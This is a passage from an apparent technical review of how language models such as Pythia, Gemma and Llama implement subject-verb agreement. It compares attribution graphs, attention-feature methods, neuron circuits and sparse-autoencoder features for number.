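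A feature can also have too many inputs to describe simply in grammatical terms. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* describes an early-stage project on Pythia-70M that trains features to depend on as few earlier features as possible. One feature, active on capitalised words after *of*, still had 169 inputs. Most of them seemed to respond to *of* in different contexts, although a single feature for the preposition might have been enough.

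### The missing choice of noun

The invented graph explains how the plural signal reaches *cabinet*, but it takes the attention weights of 0.6 and 0.3 as given. Suppose the head had divided its attention the other way round. With every feature and matrix unchanged, the inputs to the plural-verb feature would be

> plural noun: 4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = +0.60
>
> singular noun: 3 × 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.90
>
> error at *keys*: 0.35 × 0.3 / 0.6 = +0.175

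The total is −0.125, so the plural-verb feature would be inactive. Whether the model outputs *are* depends on which noun the head attends to, and the graph doesn't show why the head attends to *keys*.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) includes a small test of this link in a two-layer transformer with one head per layer. The model was trained only on agreement, using sentences with one subject and any number of prepositional phrases containing distractors. Blocking the second layer's attention from the verb position to the subject reduced accuracy to about 50 percent, the level of guessing, in three of four training runs. In the fourth, some of the information travelled through the first layer, and accuracy collapsed only when the researchers blocked both routes. Large models have many more heads and may have more alternative routes.

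Ameisen and colleagues write that this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases. One of their examples is the prompt *I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt*. The graph attributes the prediction *Sally* to the earlier word *Sally* but doesn't show why the model attended to that word.

The SAE circuits do not fill this gap for agreement, because they include only features that vary with the subject's number. A good mechanism for finding the subject should work the same way for *key* and *keys*. Both methods can therefore find the number signal but miss the features that identify the subject.

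### Explaining attention through pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended attribution graphs to include attention. A head calculates a score for each earlier token from two vectors, the residual stream at the current position (the *query* side) and at the earlier token (the *key* side). If an SAE decomposes both vectors into features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

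> score(q, k) = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k = Σ_i Σ_j f_i(q) f_j(k) · v_iᵀ W_QK v_j + other terms

W_QK is a fixed matrix of the head. Each term in the double sum is the amount by which one query feature and one key feature together raise or lower the score. Kamath and colleagues call these terms *QK attributions*. The other terms involve constants and reconstruction errors.

For *The keys to the cabinet*, the query is at *cabinet* and the key of interest is at *keys*. The strongest key feature might represent a subject, but it might equally represent the first noun in the sentence or a noun before a preposition. In other sentences, these features would make the head attend to different words. QK attributions could therefore provide direct evidence on whether a model uses the category "subject" to choose the noun, which would be a stronger finding than a feature that is active on subjects.

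The score for one noun only partly explains its weight, because a function called softmax turns the scores of all the tokens into weights that add up to 1, so the tokens compete. In the invented graph, *keys* gets about twice the weight of *cabinet* if its score is 0.7 higher, whether the two scores are 2.4 and 1.7 or 0.4 and −0.3. The important feature might therefore raise the score of *keys* or lower the score of *cabinet*. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the scores for every token, but they have no automatic way to find the features that matter for this competition.

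Researchers also need to know which attention heads carry a given link, but one link in a transcoder graph can combine many routes through several heads. This is a practical problem for agreement, because Yao and colleagues found that in Pythia-1B much of the information about the subject's number reaches the last word through the preposition. For *keys to the cabinet*, a graph without an intermediate feature at *to* would merge that route with the direct one from *keys* to *cabinet*.

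Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using residual stream SAEs at every layer, so that each link crosses only one layer. A link's attention part is then a sum with one term per head:

> Σ_h a_s a_t (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) · attention_h(p_s, p_t)

Here O_h V_h is the head's OV matrix, and p_s and p_t are the positions of the two features. Links through MLPs are no longer linear, so the method loses the main advantage of transcoders. It also again relies on residual stream dictionaries, whose errors were so damaging in the SAE circuits. Kamath and colleagues chose these dictionaries because two alternatives they tried produced even larger overall errors.

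In the *Aunt Sally* example, the extended method found heads that match features at the second *Aunt* with features for names at *Sally*, especially names of aunts and uncles. The researchers weakened the name features, but only where these heads calculate their attention scores. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Anthropic model they studied, stopped repeating *Sally* and predicted generic names for aunts. The researchers had to change between 3 and 10 percent of the model's heads, perhaps because other heads take over when one stops attending to the right word.

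The same intervention would suit agreement well. Researchers could weaken a supposed subject feature at *keys* only in the attention-score calculation, without changing the plural signal that the heads copy. If attention then moved to *cabinet* and the model switched to *is*, this would show that the feature helps find the subject. No such experiment on agreement seems to have been published.

Several other studies look for the causes of attention. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) removes a feature from the query or key side alone and measures how much the attention pattern changes. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for low-dimensional signals that one part of the model writes and a head later uses to select a token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using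 Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds small sets of directions in which queries and keys match. Some of these represent categories of meaning, and others link items that belong together in the text.

The number of possible feature pairs is a serious obstacle, since 30,000 features on each side give 900 million pairs for every attention head. Some evidence suggests that few of them matter. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) uses crosscoders, a relative of SAEs, to calculate from the weights alone how strongly each pair interacts in an attention head. Most pairs hardly interacted, and one was much stronger than all the others. Dictionaries trained directly on query and key vectors have been less successful in Pythia-70M.

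Agreement might be a relatively easy case for these methods. In Pythia-1B and Gemma 2B, earlier studies found one attention head that carries most of the information about the subject's number to the last word, so researchers could begin with that head's feature pairs. They would then have to trace how the key-side features arose, because a feature that marks the word *keys* as the subject may depend on attention in earlier layers.

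## Agreement circuits built from neurons

A transcoder replaces the neurons inside an MLP with learned features. Arora and colleagues asked whether agreement circuits need this replacement. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to rerun the benchmark of Marks and colleagues, in which features had outperformed neurons by a wide margin. The margin disappeared when they took neurons from a different place in the MLP and ranked them by a different method.

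### Before and after the last matrix

An MLP layer in Llama computes

> h = SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x
>
> MLP(x) = W_down h

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, equal to z · σ(z), where σ rises from 0 to 1 as z grows. Arora and colleagues call the 14,336 coordinates of h *MLP activations*. The last matrix, the *down-projection*, turns them into the 4,096 *MLP outputs* that the layer adds to the residual stream.

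Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any coordinate of an activation, whether or not a nonlinearity came before it. Their MLP neurons were coordinates of the MLP's output, and there is little reason to expect a single output coordinate to mean anything. Suppose one coordinate of the MLP activation h detects plural nouns. The down-projection multiplies it by a fixed column of 4,096 numbers, which spreads the plural signal over nearly all the outputs and mixes it with signals from thousands of other neurons. A circuit of MLP activations can capture this detector with one node, while a circuit of outputs might need hundreds.

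The activations are different because SiLU and the multiplication act on each coordinate separately, which favors aligning the model's computations with individual coordinates. Elhage and colleagues call this a *privileged basis*, and Arora and colleagues think it explains their result. When integrated gradients were used to rank both, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, even though there were more activations to choose from. The highest-scoring activations were also spread across the model's layers, while the highest-scoring outputs were concentrated in the last two.

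This change closed much of the gap, but SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits.

### How RelP ranks neurons

The second change was to replace integrated gradients with RelP, which scores a neuron a as

> RelP(a) = (a_clean − a_patch) · ∂m/∂a, with the gradient taken in a linearised model

Here m is the logit of the right verb minus that of the wrong one. The formula looks like attribution patching, but the gradient follows four special rules:

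| Operation | Rule for the gradient |
|---|---|
| Normalisation, x / √(mean of x² + ε) | hold the denominator constant |
| SiLU, z · σ(z) | hold σ(z) constant |
| Attention, Σ_k A_qk v_k | hold the attention weights A constant |
| Multiplication of two signals in the MLP | divide the gradient by two |

Attribution graphs freeze attention and normalisation in the same way. For SiLU, an ordinary gradient uses the slope of the curve at the input z, which can be misleading. At z = −1.28, for example, the slope is zero, so everything upstream gets no attribution, even though the output is −0.28. RelP's SiLU rule instead uses σ(z), which is 0.22 at this point. This is the output divided by the input, or the average slope between 0 and z. RelP thus computes in one backward pass an average that integrated gradients would approximate with several.

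The last rule prevents double counting. Suppose a gate signal of 1.5 multiplies another signal of 2, giving 3. Multiplying each signal by its gradient gives each a score of 3, for a total of 6. Halving the gradients brings the total back to 3. Arora and colleagues prove that, with this rule, the scores in each layer add up to the same total.

*RelP*, which introduced the method, tested it against exact patching on a task about names. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, its estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the exact effects, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. The gains were smaller for attention. On agreement in Pythia-70M, RelP improved the neuron circuits somewhat, but they remained far larger than the feature circuits. The neurons were the same kind that Marks and colleagues had used, so a better ranking method alone does not make neuron circuits as small as feature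 circuits.

### About 200 neurons

With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness in Llama, averaged over the four sentence types. Llama has about 459,000 MLP neurons per token. The SAE circuits in the comparison had the advantage of being able to include error nodes, which neuron circuits don't have or need.

The appendix reports similar experiments on two Gemma models. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits of MLP activations were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, and they came close to the SAE circuits whether the SAEs had 16,000 or 65,000 features. Gemma-2-9B showed the same pattern with 16,000 features.

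Much of the earlier advantage of features therefore came from comparing them with the wrong neurons. In the new result, the two kinds of circuit are roughly equal in size. This does not show that neurons are better, but it removes one argument for dictionaries, that only learned features can make an agreement circuit small.

The "nearly perfect" score measures only how much of the MLPs' contribution the 200 neurons reproduce. When a circuit's nodes are MLP neurons, the ablation leaves the attention heads running, and the baseline m(∅) sets only the MLP neurons to their averages. The score therefore isn't evidence that the neurons could produce agreement without the heads. It also isn't directly comparable with the 0.21 for the labelled feature circuits, because that ablation also covered attention and the residual stream.

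Arora and colleagues also searched for circuits without partner sentences, by measuring each neuron's contribution relative to zero. MLP activations again gave the smallest circuits. This kind of search could find a detector for *that* even if the detector ignores the subject's number, but they do not report whether it found any.

They also tested the links, which Marks and colleagues had not done. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, they kept only the strongest links and dropped any neuron that lost all its incoming or all its outgoing links. About 100,000 links were enough for a faithfulness above 0.8. The test is indirect because they ablated the disconnected neurons rather than the missing links, and a graph with 100,000 links is too large for a person to read.

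### Eighteen neurons and one attention head

Yao and colleagues wanted a circuit small enough to describe completely. Their circuit for Pythia-1B has three parts:

- Ten neurons at the subject, in layers 1 to 12, strengthen the plural signal.
- One attention head in layer 13 carries the subject's number to the last word.
- Eight neurons at the last word, in layers 14 and 15, affect the choice of verb form.

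Three of the last eight favour the right verb and five favour the wrong one. Ablating those five strengthens the model's preference for the right verb by about 25 percent. Yao and colleagues kept them because they wanted to describe the mechanism rather than maximise a score.

They used two scores. Let G be the average log-probability of the right verb minus that of the wrong one, G_avg the same quantity with the circuit mean-ablated, and G_swap its value when the circuit's activations come from the partner sentence. G_partner is the model's preference on the partner sentence itself, measured with the same two verbs in the same order, so it is normally negative. Then

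> necessity = (G − G_avg) / G
>
> sufficiency = (G − G_swap) / (G − G_partner)

For sentences with a prepositional phrase, ablating the circuit lowered G from 3.48 to 0.76, a necessity of 78 percent. Swapping in the partner's values changed G from 3.48 to −2.29. A complete switch to the partner's preference would have brought G to −3.48, so the swap covered 83 percent of the distance, which is the circuit's sufficiency.

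| Test sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| *The guard near the doctors* | 78% | 83% |
| *The guard that liked the doctor* | 86% | 89% |
| *The guard that the doctor liked* | 76% | 80% |
| *The guard* | 67% | 78% |
| Sentences from WikiText | 73% | 82% |

The last row covers 80 sentences from Wikipedia articles, such as *The origins of Imagism are*, for which the researchers wrote partners by hand. The circuit also works on these sentences, which don't follow the templates and use a much wider vocabulary. But nearly all of their subjects contain a prepositional phrase, so the test provides little evidence about relative clauses in natural text.

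Unlike faithfulness, sufficiency leaves the rest of the model running normally, so the circuit can rely on any computation that is the same in both sentences. Yao and colleagues chose this test partly because it is hard to define everything outside a circuit. They also compared the circuit with a larger set containing the same head and every MLP neuron in the same layers and positions. That set has about 6,000 times as many neurons but reached only 83 percent necessity and 88 percent sufficiency.

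The head alone has a necessity of 67 percent and a sufficiency of 68 percent, so describing the circuit as "18 neurons" understates the head's contribution. The ten subject neurons can still be important, because much of their effect reaches the verb through the head, and replacing the head's values replaces that effect too.

Yao and colleagues searched the head's 256-dimensional value output for a single direction that controls the verb. They used *distributed alignment search*, which trains a direction on pairs of sentences so that swapping the activation along it makes the model switch to the other sentence's verb. The direction they found had a necessity and a sufficiency of about 71 percent each, slightly more than the whole head. The other 255 dimensions scored slightly below zero on both measures.

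Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the circuit is incomplete. It omits a second head in layer 15 and neurons at the preposition, both of which carry some of the number signal. They also left out the layer 0 MLP because ablating it damaged the model's predictions generally, though it may construct the number signal. They made several judgment calls in building the circuit, choosing 21 candidate neurons with the help of RelP and distributed alignment search, then removing the three that mattered least.

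A model can get agreement right without having a small circuit for it. Pythia-1B learned agreement within the first 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps. Yao and colleagues then needed an estimated 555 neurons at the subject to reach 50 percent on both scores. By the end of training they needed 31, although the model's accuracy had not improved. Across ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410M, the number fell from between 345 and 766 to between 6 and 255. How well neurons work as units may therefore depend on the model and how long it has trained.

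### How readable the agreement neurons are

A small circuit is useful only if people can work out what its parts do. Human raters preferred features to neurons in Pythia-70M, but they did not rate MLP activations, so their ratings cannot settle whether features are easier to interpret than those. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) made a more relevant comparison in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. In Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, they found random SAE features significantly more interpretable and specific than random MLP neurons. However, the neurons in an agreement circuit are not a random sample, so this result may not hold for them.

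Arora and colleagues examined a circuit of 500 neurons for agreement across a prepositional phrase, as in *The secretaries near the cars*. Of the 100 highest-scoring neurons they list, 14 are at the subject, 4 at the preposition and 82 at the last word. The neurons at the subject and preposition mostly encode the noun's number, and those at the last word, in later layers, encode the number of the coming verb. Some have fairly clear grammatical roles:

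- A neuron in layer 17 is positive on plural nouns in several languages.
- A neuron in layer 19 is negative on plural subjects in English, such as *they* and *The most common types*.
- A neuron in layer 29 responds before forms of *be* in several languages.
- A neuron in layer 30 is positive at the end of English noun phrases joined by *and*, and negative on plural verbs and nouns in other languages.

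The layer 19 neuron has an effect at all three words. The last word, *cars*, is the same in both sentences, so the neuron's value there must depend on the grammatical number of *secretaries*. The neuron resembles the Gemma features that track the number of a noun phrase, but the published scores do not show whether it stays active throughout the phrase.

None of the four neurons at the preposition has a label like "start of a modifier", and three of them are also on the list for the subject. They may just be repeating the noun's number. The feature circuits had boundary detectors at this position, so features may be more informative there than neurons, if the features' labels are right.

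The descriptions of these neurons written by a language model are much worse than the manual ones. For the layer 19 neuron, one description concerns the Portuguese word *podem* ("they can") and the other "direct references to objects or concepts". Neither mentions plural subjects. The researchers also chose the examples in the list above themselves, without independent ratings. In a separate circuit for state capitals, they hand-picked 23 of 257 neurons for their particularly meaningful descriptions, which suggests that many of the others were harder to interpret.

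Arora and colleagues list the number of neurons as a limitation and call for better ways to group and describe them. Their follow-up, *ADAG* (2026), automatically groups the neurons in a circuit and describes each group. This could make a circuit of 200 neurons easier to follow, but a good description of a group would not make its individual neurons more specific.

Yao and colleagues have stronger evidence for their ten subject neurons. They measured each neuron's activation on 447 pairs of singular and plural nouns and 144 non-nouns, all placed after *The*. One neuron in layer 9 averaged 3.55 on plurals, −0.11 on singulars and −0.09 on non-nouns, and all ten showed the same pattern, so "plural noun" describes them well in this context. The test doesn't show that the neurons detect subjects, since every noun followed *The* at the start of a text. A few non-nouns could also have produced strong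 responses even though the average was near zero.

Neurons may behave less consistently when they activate weakly. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared neurons with transcoder features in Gemma 3 4B, using an automated test of how well the examples that activate a unit can be told apart from those that activate other units. Neurons did about as well as features when the examples came from their strongest activations, but clearly worse when they came from the whole range. The paper also treated the positive and negative sides of each neuron as separate units, which makes sense because the two sides of the layer 30 neuron in Llama respond to different things.

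Many transcoder features were near-copies of single neurons. In the late layers of several models, these features made up more than half of feature activity. They were also the most likely to reappear when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start. If many agreement features are also near-copies of neurons, a transcoder graph and a neuron graph could contain many of the same verb-form detectors under different names, but nobody has checked this yet.

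The remaining features can be more specific than any neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature activated most strongly on the right phrase in 76 percent of cases, while neurons almost never did. For the Russian word for *red*, the model used three neurons that also responded to unrelated things, while transcoder features combined two to four neurons into a cleaner signal for the colour. A grammatical category could be spread over several neurons in the same way. However, features of this kind vary more between training runs, and Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself represents them.

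### Attention and the residual stream

MLP neurons would cover only part of the model even if they were perfectly readable. Agreement across a relative clause depends on attention heads moving the subject's number, and no nonlinearity acts on each coordinate of those heads' outputs. In Pythia-1B, for example, the number channel is one direction in a 256-dimensional space, so researchers had to search for it instead of picking a coordinate. An SAE trained on attention outputs might find such a direction without labelled sentence pairs.

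The same applies to the residual stream, where several heads and MLPs can all add to one plural signal. A residual stream feature could represent the total, such as the grammatical number of the current noun phrase, while a neuron circuit would show only the separate contributions from the MLPs. This is the best remaining reason to use features for agreement. But reconstruction errors also did the most damage in the residual stream, so using features there covers more of the signal but leaves a larger part unexplained.

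## Plural features and agreement routes in Pythia-70M

Solinsky and Pakhomov trained SAEs on the vector that each attention and MLP layer of Pythia-70M adds to the residual stream, rather than on the stream itself. They also trained SAEs on the model's embedding and unembedding matrices. The embedding matrix gives each token its starting vector, so its features describe a token before the model has used any context. The unembedding matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token, so its features directly raise the scores of particular tokens.

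They took three sets of sentences from Marks and colleagues, with agreement across a relative clause, across a prepositional phrase and within a relative clause. They added 200 pairs with longer relative clauses, such as *The birds that he's out in the woods looking for*.

Each feature's name gives its location in the model. For example, 4:attn:429 is feature 429 in the attention output of layer 4. Layers are numbered from 0 to 5. The prefixes *we* and *wu* stand for the embedding and unembedding matrices.

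### One measure for 367 verbs

Most agreement studies compare the two forms of one verb at a time, often *is* and *are*. But *is* also begins the progressive (*is running*), and *has* begins the perfect (*has run*). A researcher who uses only one such pair could mistake features that represent these constructions for features that represent number.

Word frequency can also make agreement tests misleading. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* found that early in training, Pythia models nearly always prefer *is* to *are*, whatever the subject. With other verbs they prefer the plural form, such as *admire* over *admires*. In both cases, the preferred form is more frequent in the training text. A test that used only one of these pairs would therefore wrongly suggest that the models have a general preference for singular or plural verbs at this stage.

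Solinsky and Pakhomov therefore combined 367 verbs. They required both forms of a verb to be single tokens, which rules out *uphold* because Pythia splits *upholds* into *up* and *holds*. They also dropped words that are often nouns, such as *houses*. Leaving out some corrections, their measure is

> B = Σ_v w(v) · ln(P(v, singular) / P(v, plural))
>
> w(v) = −1 / ln(P(v, singular) + P(v, plural))

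B is higher when the model favors singular verbs more strongly. The weight w reduces the influence of verbs that the model is unlikely to produce in either form, because its choices between their forms are noisy. After *The dogs that the cat sees*, Pythia gives the wrong form *shoots* a probability of 0.00007 and the right form *shoot* 0.00005. But the weight falls slowly as a verb's total probability drops. A verb with a total probability of 10 percent has a weight of 0.43, and one with 0.01 percent still has 0.11, so *is*, *has* and *does* cannot dominate B.

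Solinsky and Pakhomov apply the corrections when they edit a feature and measure the result. The corrections shrink the score if the edit makes both forms of a verb more likely or both less likely, or if it changes how likely the model is to produce any of the verbs. An edit that changes the topic therefore counts for less than one that changes only grammatical number. The researchers chose these corrections after exploratory tests, so the exact size of the effects below depends partly on their choices.

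### Screening and swapping

The dictionaries contain far too many features to test each one in full. Solinsky and Pakhomov first looked for features whose strengths differ between singular and plural sentences, using a statistic called Cliff's delta:

> δ = P(plural strength > singular strength) − P(plural strength < singular strength)

Each probability refers to a randomly chosen plural sentence and a randomly chosen singular one. Suppose a feature has strengths of 3, 4 and 1 on three plural sentences and 0, 0 and 2 on three singular ones. The plural strength is higher in eight of the nine pairs and lower in one, so δ is 7/9, or 0.78. A value of 1 means that the two groups do not overlap. The researchers dropped features with a δ between −0.7 and 0.7. They then used gradients to select the features at each token that were most likely to affect the verb.

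A large δ shows only that a feature differs with number. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues point out in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* that a model may encode a property without using it, and that removing an encoding the model does use should harm its performance. Pythia-70M has more features that mark plural nouns than features that affect the verb.

The decisive test swaps a feature's values between the two sentences of a pair. Let B_s and B_p be the measure on the singular and plural sentences. B_p→s is its value on the plural sentence when the feature has its singular strength, and B_s→p is the reverse. The feature then has two strengths:

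> singularising strength = (B_p→s − B_p) / (B_s − B_p)
>
> pluralising strength = (B_s→p − B_s) / (B_p − B_s)

Each strength is the fraction of the gap between the two sentences' preferences that changing one feature closes. Yao and colleagues define the sufficiency of a whole circuit in the same way, but Solinsky and Pakhomov measure the two directions separately. Suppose, using invented values, that B is 2 on the singular sentence and −2 on the plural one. If removing a plural feature from the plural sentence raises B to 0.56, the singularising strength is 2.56 / 4 = 0.64. If adding it to the singular sentence lowers B only to 1.16, the pluralising strength is 0.84 / 4 = 0.21. These two strengths are the actual ones for the leading plural feature in Pythia's embedding matrix, for agreement across a relative clause.

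Solinsky and Pakhomov kept features with a strength above 0.2 in either direction. They used the same formula to test links between features, replacing B with the strength of a later feature. For example, 0:mlp:134 marks plural nouns at the subject, and 5:attn:966 promotes plural verbs at the last token. Setting the first to its singular value moved the second 75 percent of the way to its own singular value.

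Solinsky and Pakhomov identify these links with full-sized interventions, whereas the links in the earlier Pythia circuit came from gradients. But they test features and links one at a time and give no faithfulness score for a complete circuit.

### Three routes to the verb

The resulting circuits contain three routes, which differ in how many times attention moves the subject's number to another token:

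| Route | Example | Path of the number signal |
|---|---|---|
| No hop | The man that the dog … | stays at *dog* |
| One hop | The dogs that the woman sees … | from *dogs* to *sees* |
| Two hops | The dogs that the woman sees … | from *dogs* to *that*, then to *sees* |

In the no-hop example, the next verb agrees with *dog*, the last token, so the model does not have to move information from an earlier token. This route uses some verb features in the layer 4 MLP that the other routes do not.

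Agreement across a relative clause or a prepositional phrase uses both of the other routes. In sentences with a prepositional phrase, the intermediate stop is the preposition. Solinsky and Pakhomov found no route with three or more hops, and the only intermediate stop they found was the token right after the subject. Even with the longer relative clauses, every important feature was at the subject, the token after it or the last token. The earlier Pythia circuit uses the same three positions, although the dictionaries and the test are different.

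The routes all end at wu:3016, a feature of the unembedding matrix that promotes singular forms such as *is*, *includes* and *teaches*. In all the sentence types, a plural subject affects the verb most by suppressing this feature. Other features promote plural verbs, but they matter less.

Researchers do not know what activates wu:3016. To find out, they would have to compare these sentences with ones in which no verb can follow.

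### The double negative at *that*

On the two-hop route, a plural subject promotes a plural verb partly by suppressing a suppressor. The feature 2:attn:1119 is active at the token after a singular subject, and it inhibits 4:attn:429, which promotes plural verbs. The chain runs as follows:

| Step | *The dog that the woman sees* | *The dogs that the woman sees* |
|---|---|---|
| Plural-noun features at the subject | weak | strong |
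| 2:attn:1119 at *that* | strong | weak |
| 4:attn:429 at *sees* | weak | strong |
| Effect on the verb | favours *is* | favours *are* |

A plural noun suppresses 2:attn:1119, which otherwise inhibits 4:attn:429 and keeps plural verbs unlikely. The same chain appeared in the prepositional sentences and in both sets where the verb follows a relative clause. Another feature at the same token, 2:attn:4007, activates more strongly after a plural subject and promotes 4:attn:429.

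An attribution graph of the plural sentence alone would omit 2:attn:1119 or give it little influence, even though the feature's weak activation on that sentence helps produce *are*.

The double negative also gives a different account of the features at the word *that*. Marks and colleagues labelled most of theirs as detectors for the start of a phrase or clause, whereas Solinsky and Pakhomov describe theirs by grammatical number, as a singular and a plural feature that compete. The two descriptions are compatible if a feature responds to *that* after a plural noun, but the swap test directly supports only the description by number.

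### Why the plural spreads into the clause

When the main subject is plural, 4:attn:429 is active at every token of the relative clause, not just at the end before the main verb. Pythia "sprays and prays" the plural information, as Solinsky and Pakhomov put it, copying it throughout the clause even though none of the features in the middle had an important effect on the main verb.

The copies interfere with agreement for the verb inside the clause. After *The lawyers that the minister*, the next verb should be singular, to agree with *minister*. The no-hop route favours a singular verb, but 4:attn:429 is also active at *minister* because of *lawyers*, and it favours a plural verb. When the researchers removed this feature from the last token of such sentences, the preference for singular verbs rose and much of the interference disappeared.

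Unlike in the familiar kind of attraction, the interfering noun here is farther from the verb than the true subject, so making the verb agree with the nearest noun could not cause this error. The error comes from a signal that is useful later in the sentence but reaches the wrong verb first. A number tracker like the one Marks and colleagues found in Gemma would avoid it, because that tracker is inactive on singular noun phrases inside the plural one.

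Solinsky and Pakhomov attribute the weaker interference in *The lawyer that the ministers* to the two-hop route, which promotes plural verbs more effectively than singular ones. Finlayson and colleagues saw the same imbalance in GPT-2's output. A singular main subject only slightly reduced the model's preference for the right verb inside the clause. A plural main subject greatly reduced that preference when the clause's own subject was singular and greatly increased it when the clause's subject was plural. A plural signal leaking into the clause would have these effects, but nobody has looked for the corresponding feature in GPT-2.

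People also make far more agreement errors with a plural distractor than with a singular one. Linzen and colleagues found the same pattern in their LSTM, but the difference was much smaller.

Other models also spread the subject's number over several words. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (2023) studied BERT, an older transformer that reads the words on both sides of a gap. BERT encodes the number that controls the verb at the subject's position in the first layer and at the verb's position in the last. In the middle layers, the encoding is distributed over several positions, especially when a sentence contains more than one cue to the subject's number.

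### Plural as the marked form

Solinsky and Pakhomov expected to find singular-noun features alongside the plural ones, but in Pythia they found singular ones only with sentences that had long relative clauses. They then trained SAEs on the embedding matrices of Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8B and tested every feature. Across the three models, they list 15 embedding features that affect the verb, 14 of which mark plural nouns.

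They conclude that the models represent number *privatively*, marking plural nouns and leaving singular nouns unmarked. A *binary* representation would have a separate mark for each.

For each leading feature, the table gives the singularising strength before the slash and the pluralising strength after it. A dash means the feature did not pass the threshold of 0.2 for that sentence type.

| Model | Feature | Across a relative clause | Across a prepositional phrase | Within a relative clause |
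|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | we:97 | 0.64 / 0.21 | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.74 / 0.19 |
| Pythia-70M | we:365 | 0.55 / 0.11 | 0.51 / 0.12 | 0.62 / 0.07 |
| Pythia-70M | we:1173 | 0.53 / 0.13 | 0.50 / 0.12 | 0.72 / 0.10 |
| Pythia-70M | we:108 | 0.53 / 0.11 | 0.55 / 0.15 | 0.56 / 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-2b | we:533 | 0.56 / 0.26 | 0.47 / 0.25 | 1.10 / 0.37 |
| Gemma-2-2b | we:18 | 0.34 / 0.03 | – | 0.64 / −0.04 |
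| Llama-3.1-8B | we:440 | 0.46 / 0.69 | 0.33 / 0.67 | 0.88 / 0.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | we:936 | 0.21 / 0.15 | 0.21 / 0.18 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | we:5548 (singular) | – | – | 0.32 / 0.32 |

In Pythia and Gemma, removing a plural feature from a plural noun has a much larger effect than adding it to a singular one. The reverse is true of Llama's main plural feature in all three sentence types, while its weaker features have about equally strong effects when added or removed.

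The two swaps change the activation by the same amount in opposite directions, so their strengths would be equal if the rest of the model responded linearly. Because they differ, Pythia's response must be nonlinear. Its eight features for agreement across a relative clause have singularising strengths that add up to 3.6, where 1 is a complete switch, but their pluralising strengths add up to only 0.79. Pythia may produce a plural verb only when several plural features are active together, so that losing any one of them disrupts the plural and gaining one is not enough to produce it. The corrections built into B may also contribute to the difference.

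Llama's results support only part of the privative account. Nearly all of its number features mark the plural, but adding the main one to a singular noun works well. Sparsity might also favour dictionaries that leave the singular unmarked, so the count of 14 out of 15 is weaker evidence about the models.

#### Evidence without dictionaries

Yao and colleagues found ten plural-detecting neurons in Pythia-1B, which provide a check that doesn't involve an SAE. Six of these neurons separate plural from singular nouns better than any other neuron in their layer.

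At the last word, however, the same circuit has neurons for both singular and plural. One promotes plural verbs and averages 2.88 after plural subjects and −0.06 after singular ones. Another promotes singular verbs and averages 1.67 after singular subjects and −0.05 after plural ones. Pythia-70M also has a strong singular-verb feature, in wu:3016. The privative description therefore seems to fit nouns better than verbs.

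LSTMs, an older architecture than transformers, also show signs of a singular default. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, split an LSTM's output scores into contributions from words and from the network's *intercepts*, the constants it adds regardless of the input. They predicted the verb from the intercepts' contribution alone. This gave the right verb 98.8 percent of the time in sentences with a singular subject and a plural distractor, but never in sentences with a plural subject and a singular distractor. The LSTM needed evidence from the noun to choose a plural verb, but not to choose a singular one.

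The frequency of the verb forms does not explain this default. In the LSTM's training text, the plural forms used in the test were more than five times as common as the singular ones.

Defaulting to the singular also does not make singular agreement easier. Finlayson and colleagues found that GPT-2 preferred the right verb more strongly with plural subjects than with singular ones, whatever the sentence structure or distractor. A default is what the model does without a number signal, and we can infer little from it about how strongly the model prefers the right verb once it has one.

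Linguists have long called the plural the *marked* number, and Solinsky and Pakhomov cite brain studies in which plural nouns produce more cortical activity than singular ones. They suggest that the asymmetry comes from the language that both people and models learn from rather than from the learner, which would explain why such different systems share it. They did not test this by changing a model's training text.

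### Plurals for people, objects and the arts

Pythia's plural features also differ in meaning. The words on which three of the embedding features are strongest fall into recognisable groups:

| Feature | Main group | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| we:108 | people and organisations | *men*, *farmers*, *voters*, *companies* |
| we:1173 | concrete objects | *lamps*, *tables*, *screws*, *bottles* |
| we:365 | art, learning and faith | *poems*, *songs*, *professors*, *monks* |

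The boundaries between the groups are imprecise. The list for objects includes *bees* and *ghosts*, and *artists* appears in the lists for both people and the arts.

A feature can also affect agreement with nouns outside its group. The object feature has a singularising strength of 0.53 for agreement across a relative clause, even though the subjects in these sentences are typically people, such as *athlete* and *lawyer*. It must therefore also be somewhat active on plural nouns for people. The labels describe where each feature is most active, and a longer list of weaker examples might look much more like plural nouns in general.

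Meaning-specific plurals may reflect how English speakers use plural nouns. Shafaei-Bajestan, Moradipour-Tari and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic properties of English nominal pluralization*, studied this in word2vec, an early method that learns one vector for each word from the words around it. For 14,699 nouns, they subtracted the singular vector from the plural one:

> shift(pen) = vector(pens) − vector(pen)

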